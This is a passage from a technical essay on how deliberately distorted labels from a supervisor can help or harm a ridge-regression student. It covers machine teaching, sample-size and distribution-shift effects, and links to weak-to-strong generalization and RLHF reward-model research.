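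### Knowing how the student errs

Choosing labels to offset a learner's errors is an older idea than the distillation results. In machine teaching, a teacher who knows both the target model and the learner's algorithm designs a training set for that learner. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, worked out the smallest such training sets for several linear methods. Ridge regression without an intercept needs only one example, regardless of the number of features, if the input is a multiple of the true coefficients and the label is raised by the right amount. Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 1) and the penalty is 1. For the input (1, 1), the true label is 2, from which the student learns (0.67, 0.67). If the teacher raises the label to 3, the student learns (1, 1) exactly.

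The size of the correction depends on the penalty. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) points out that a teacher who knows the student uses ridge regression, but doesn't know the penalty, cannot teach the exact coefficients with any finite training set. The teacher can still estimate the penalty by asking the student for a prediction on a new input.

The supervisor in the two-stage model needs the same kind of knowledge to set its gains. For ridge regression, the first premise is easy to meet because anyone can estimate the feature variances from unlabelled inputs, and whoever trains the student knows the number of examples and the penalty. Ildiz and colleagues leave the theory for neural networks to future work, so a supervisor there would have to rely on probing.

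### How precise the distortion must be

The student's risk along each direction is a parabola in the gain, with its minimum at the best gain gᵢ. A gain of 2gᵢ − 1 therefore gives the same risk as the true label, which has a gain of 1, and every gain between the two gives a lower risk. In the running example, this range is 1 to 1.38 for the strong directions and −0.26 to 1 for the weak ones.

The supervisor can therefore help even when it gives the weak coefficients slightly the wrong sign, because the student's lower variance makes up for the added bias. The student learns only a fifth of each weak coefficient, so with a gain of −0.26 its average coefficient is −0.05 times the true one, compared with 0.2 times under true labels.

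An error in one group can cancel the benefit from the other. With the weak gain at its best value, the student outperforms one trained on true labels for any strong gain between 0.75 and 1.64. With the strong gain at its best value, the same holds for any weak gain between −0.33 and 1.07.

A cautious supervisor can move each gain only halfway from 1 to its best value. This still achieves three quarters of the improvement, because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best gain. In the running example, the halfway gains are 1.10 and 0.68, and the student's risk is 0.543. Even if the estimated correction is too large, halfway gains help as long as it is less than four times the correction the student needs.

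The supervisor's estimates of the coefficients b may also be wrong. They need to be accurate in the strong directions but can be very inaccurate in the weak ones. If the estimates contain random errors, the supervisor multiplies those errors by the best gains along with everything else. Each unit of prediction error then adds sᵢgᵢ to the student's risk, or 0.95 in the strong directions and 0.07 in the weak ones. The benefit of 0.133 disappears if the strong errors reach 0.14, which is 14% of the strong signal energy. The weak errors would have to reach 1.8, more than three times the weak signal energy.

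### How a useful distortion becomes harmful

The best gains depend on the sample size, so a supervisor designed for one student can harm another that has more data. The table shows the student's risk in the running example for different numbers of noise-free examples.

| Student's examples | True labels | Best supervisor for 100 examples | Best supervisor for the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
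| 50 | 0.952 | 0.761 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 0.643 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| 200 | 0.318 | 0.378 | 0.302 |
| 350 or more | 0 | 0.236 | 0 |

The supervisor designed for 100 examples stops helping once the student has about 164 examples. With 200 examples, the best gains are 1.05 and 0.80, and the old gains of 1.19 and 0.37 are outside the useful range in both groups. With 350 or more, the student reproduces its supervisor exactly, including its errors. The truncated supervisor becomes harmful with fewer examples and does more harm, because it omits all of the weak signal. Its student has a risk of 0.508 with 200 examples.

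Wu and colleagues calculate how much error a supervisor's missing features still cause when the student has unlimited data. This error equals the signal energy that the student can represent but the supervisor cannot, which is 0.5 for the truncated supervisor in the running example.

Overestimating how much data the student has is safer than underestimating it. For a student with 100 examples, the supervisor designed for 200 distorts in the right directions, but less than it should. It would lower the student's risk from 0.643 to 0.573, about half of the possible improvement.

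Inputs that differ from the training inputs can also undo the benefit. Suppose the weak features vary more in use than in training, while the strong ones stay the same. The best supervisor's student loses its advantage over the true-label student when the weak variance reaches about 3.5 times its training value. The truncated supervisor's student loses it at 1.6 times. Both supervisors give up accuracy along the weak directions to gain it along the strong ones, which helps only while the weak directions matter little.

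### The circularity objection

The supervisor has to know b to give the best labels, but anyone who knows b could use it directly and skip the student. Zhu and colleagues raise the same objection to machine teaching, and reply that some learners can be taught only through data. A geologist who can sort rocks into three types can't put the rule directly into a student's mind, so the geologist has to choose rocks to show. An attacker who wants a spam filter to let certain messages through can't edit the filter, but can send it emails to learn from. This reply is weak for linear regression, because anyone can copy the coefficients from one model into another.

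Zhu and colleagues also describe people who know exactly what they want from a model but can't write it down as parameters. For example, someone may recognise the information they need in any web page but have no formula for finding it. Such a person can give true labels on request, and in the regression model this is enough to produce the best labels. The best label for an input x is the sum of xᵢgᵢbᵢ over all directions, which is also the true label of an input with components gᵢxᵢ. Because the gains gᵢ don't depend on b, one could edit each input, ask for the true label of the edited version, and attach that label to the original. In the running example, the edit would enlarge the strong components by 19% and reduce the weak ones to 37% of their size.

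Getting the best labels without knowing b requires the edited inputs and their true labels, but in this model it would be better to train the student on those pairs directly. Every label would then be true, and the formula of Patil and colleagues for shifted inputs gives a risk of 0.451, compared with 0.510 when the same labels go with the original inputs. Attaching the labels to the original inputs makes sense only if the student can't train on the edited ones.

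The objection applies only partly to truncation, because the supervisor needs only the strong coefficients, and a supervisor with only the strong features might produce truncated labels unintentionally. But it still has to learn those coefficients, which took about 290 true labels in the running example.

The result is useful even if nobody builds the best supervisor, because it sets a limit on how much a supervisor with fixed coefficients can help. No such supervisor can bring this student's risk below 0.510, no matter how much information is used to build it. Better labels of this kind can therefore remove at most about a fifth of the student's error. Any further reduction has to come from more examples, different inputs or a different student.

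### Cheaper ways to help the student

A student trained on 100 labels from the best supervisor reaches a risk of 0.510, and one trained on true labels needs about 133 to match it. Perfect knowledge and an ideal distortion therefore help as much as about 33 more true labels. The benefit is larger for rougher signals, as in the earlier power-law example, where matching the best supervisor took 2.6 times as many true labels.

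Someone who can choose the training inputs has even less reason to distort the labels. In the example from machine teaching, a ridgeless student would learn (1, 1) exactly from the input (1, 1) and its true label, 2. With a penalty of 1, the teacher could use the input (10, 10) with its true label, 20, and the student would learn (0.995, 0.995). Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who can choose any inputs but must label them correctly, from a lying teacher, who can attach any label to any input. They note that lying may raise ethical questions in education. In these examples, the honest teacher does as well as the lying one, or almost as well. The supervisor in the two-stage model has to distort the labels because its inputs are random and it controls nothing else.

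Tuning the student is another alternative, but the comparison with ridge penalties showed that whether it does as well depends on where the signal lies. The two remedies can also interfere with each other. If the weak directions carry no signal, combining the best supervisor with the best penalty, without adjusting either for the other, gives a risk of 0.049, slightly worse than either gives alone, because both correct the same shrinkage. Anyone designing a supervisor to distort its labels therefore has to know about any correction that the student's trainers have already made.

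### What carries over to supervising AI systems

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, connect this kind of theory with people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Like Burns and colleagues, they treat people as the weak supervisors. Their central quantity is the misfit, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and its supervisor's. They prove that

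student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

if the student has unlimited data, can represent the truth, and chooses from a convex set of functions, such as all linear functions of its features. The student is then the point in the set closest to the supervisor. The truth also lies in the set, so whatever the student fails to reproduce must be the supervisor's mistake.

Charikar and colleagues suggest picking, from several weak supervisors, the one with the smallest error minus misfit. They also ask how to obtain weak models that misfit the student badly, a question they call perhaps counterintuitive. This is a case for a different kind of imperfection from that of Ildiz and colleagues. For Charikar and colleagues, the supervisor's errors are useful only in the sense that the student can reject them, whereas Ildiz and colleagues stress that their student fits its supervisor's labels completely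 and benefits from doing so.

The selection rule fails when the student has few examples. In the running example, error minus misfit is −0.643 for the truth, 0.057 for the best supervisor and 0.429 for the truncated one. Following the rule would mean choosing the truth, whose student is the worst of the three. With only 100 examples, the misfit is largely correct signal that the student has not learned. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose version for limited data has extra error terms that shrink only with the fourth root of the number of examples.

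The distinction between shaped and ordinary error matters most for human supervisors. People make mistakes because they are tired, misinformed or working beyond their expertise, and those mistakes are unrelated to the directions in which a particular student learns poorly. In the regression model, errors unrelated to the truth always make the student worse than true labels would. A student may filter out some of them, which limits the damage from bad supervision but gives no reason to prefer it. The third premise is also hardest to meet with human supervisors. A supervisor has to know the strong directions well to distort them usefully, and people overseeing a system more capable than themselves may not know them well enough. They would also have few true labels to check whether a distortion had helped.

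The closest parallels in current practice come from reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model, fitted to people's preferences, scores a language model's answers, and training raises the probability of answers with high scores. Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, meaning how often they rank two answers in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. This happens when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the language model is likely to produce. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. Training can be faster with a much less accurate reward model that spreads the scores of likely answers more widely. The best reward model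 also depends on the language model, because different language models are likely to produce different answers. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy reward sometimes led to better performance than training on the true reward.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a distortion that someone could introduce on purpose. In the paper's simplest case, training raises the score the language model gives an answer at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 1% of the time (reward 1), a half-right answer 30% of the time (reward 0.5) and a wrong answer otherwise (reward 0). The average reward is 0.16, so the correct answer's score rises at a rate of 0.0084 and the half-right answer's at 0.102, twelve times as fast. If the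 reward model wrongly gives the half-right answer 0, the average falls to 0.01. The correct answer's score then rises at 0.0099, and the half-right answer's score starts to fall.

Shang and colleagues prove that rewarding mediocre answers truthfully can stall training near them for an arbitrarily long time. Distorting that reward can help when the language model is more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one, so the right distortion depends on the student, as it does in regression. They also classify other reward errors as harmful or harmless, and adjust the usual accuracy measure to count mainly the harmful ones. The adjusted measures usually predict a language model's performance after training better than plain accuracy, although the correlation can still be weak.

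These results support the general claim that a supervisor's accuracy is different from its usefulness, but they don't confirm the regression result because the mechanism is different. In both papers, a distorted reward helps by speeding up training, whereas the regression student trains to completion and the distortion changes the solution it reaches. Xie and colleagues argue that distillation in general also speeds up training rather than improving the final model.

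Evidence from large-scale distillation of language models is mixed. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a capacity gap, in which a more capable teacher makes the student worse beyond some point. A less accurate supervisor can therefore work better in practice, at least for a student that learns much less well than its teacher. But Xie and colleagues summarise the same experiments as showing that, with enough data, even a student with an optimally chosen teacher does not outperform the same model trained directly on true labels. In the regression theory, the same is true of a student with more examples than features.
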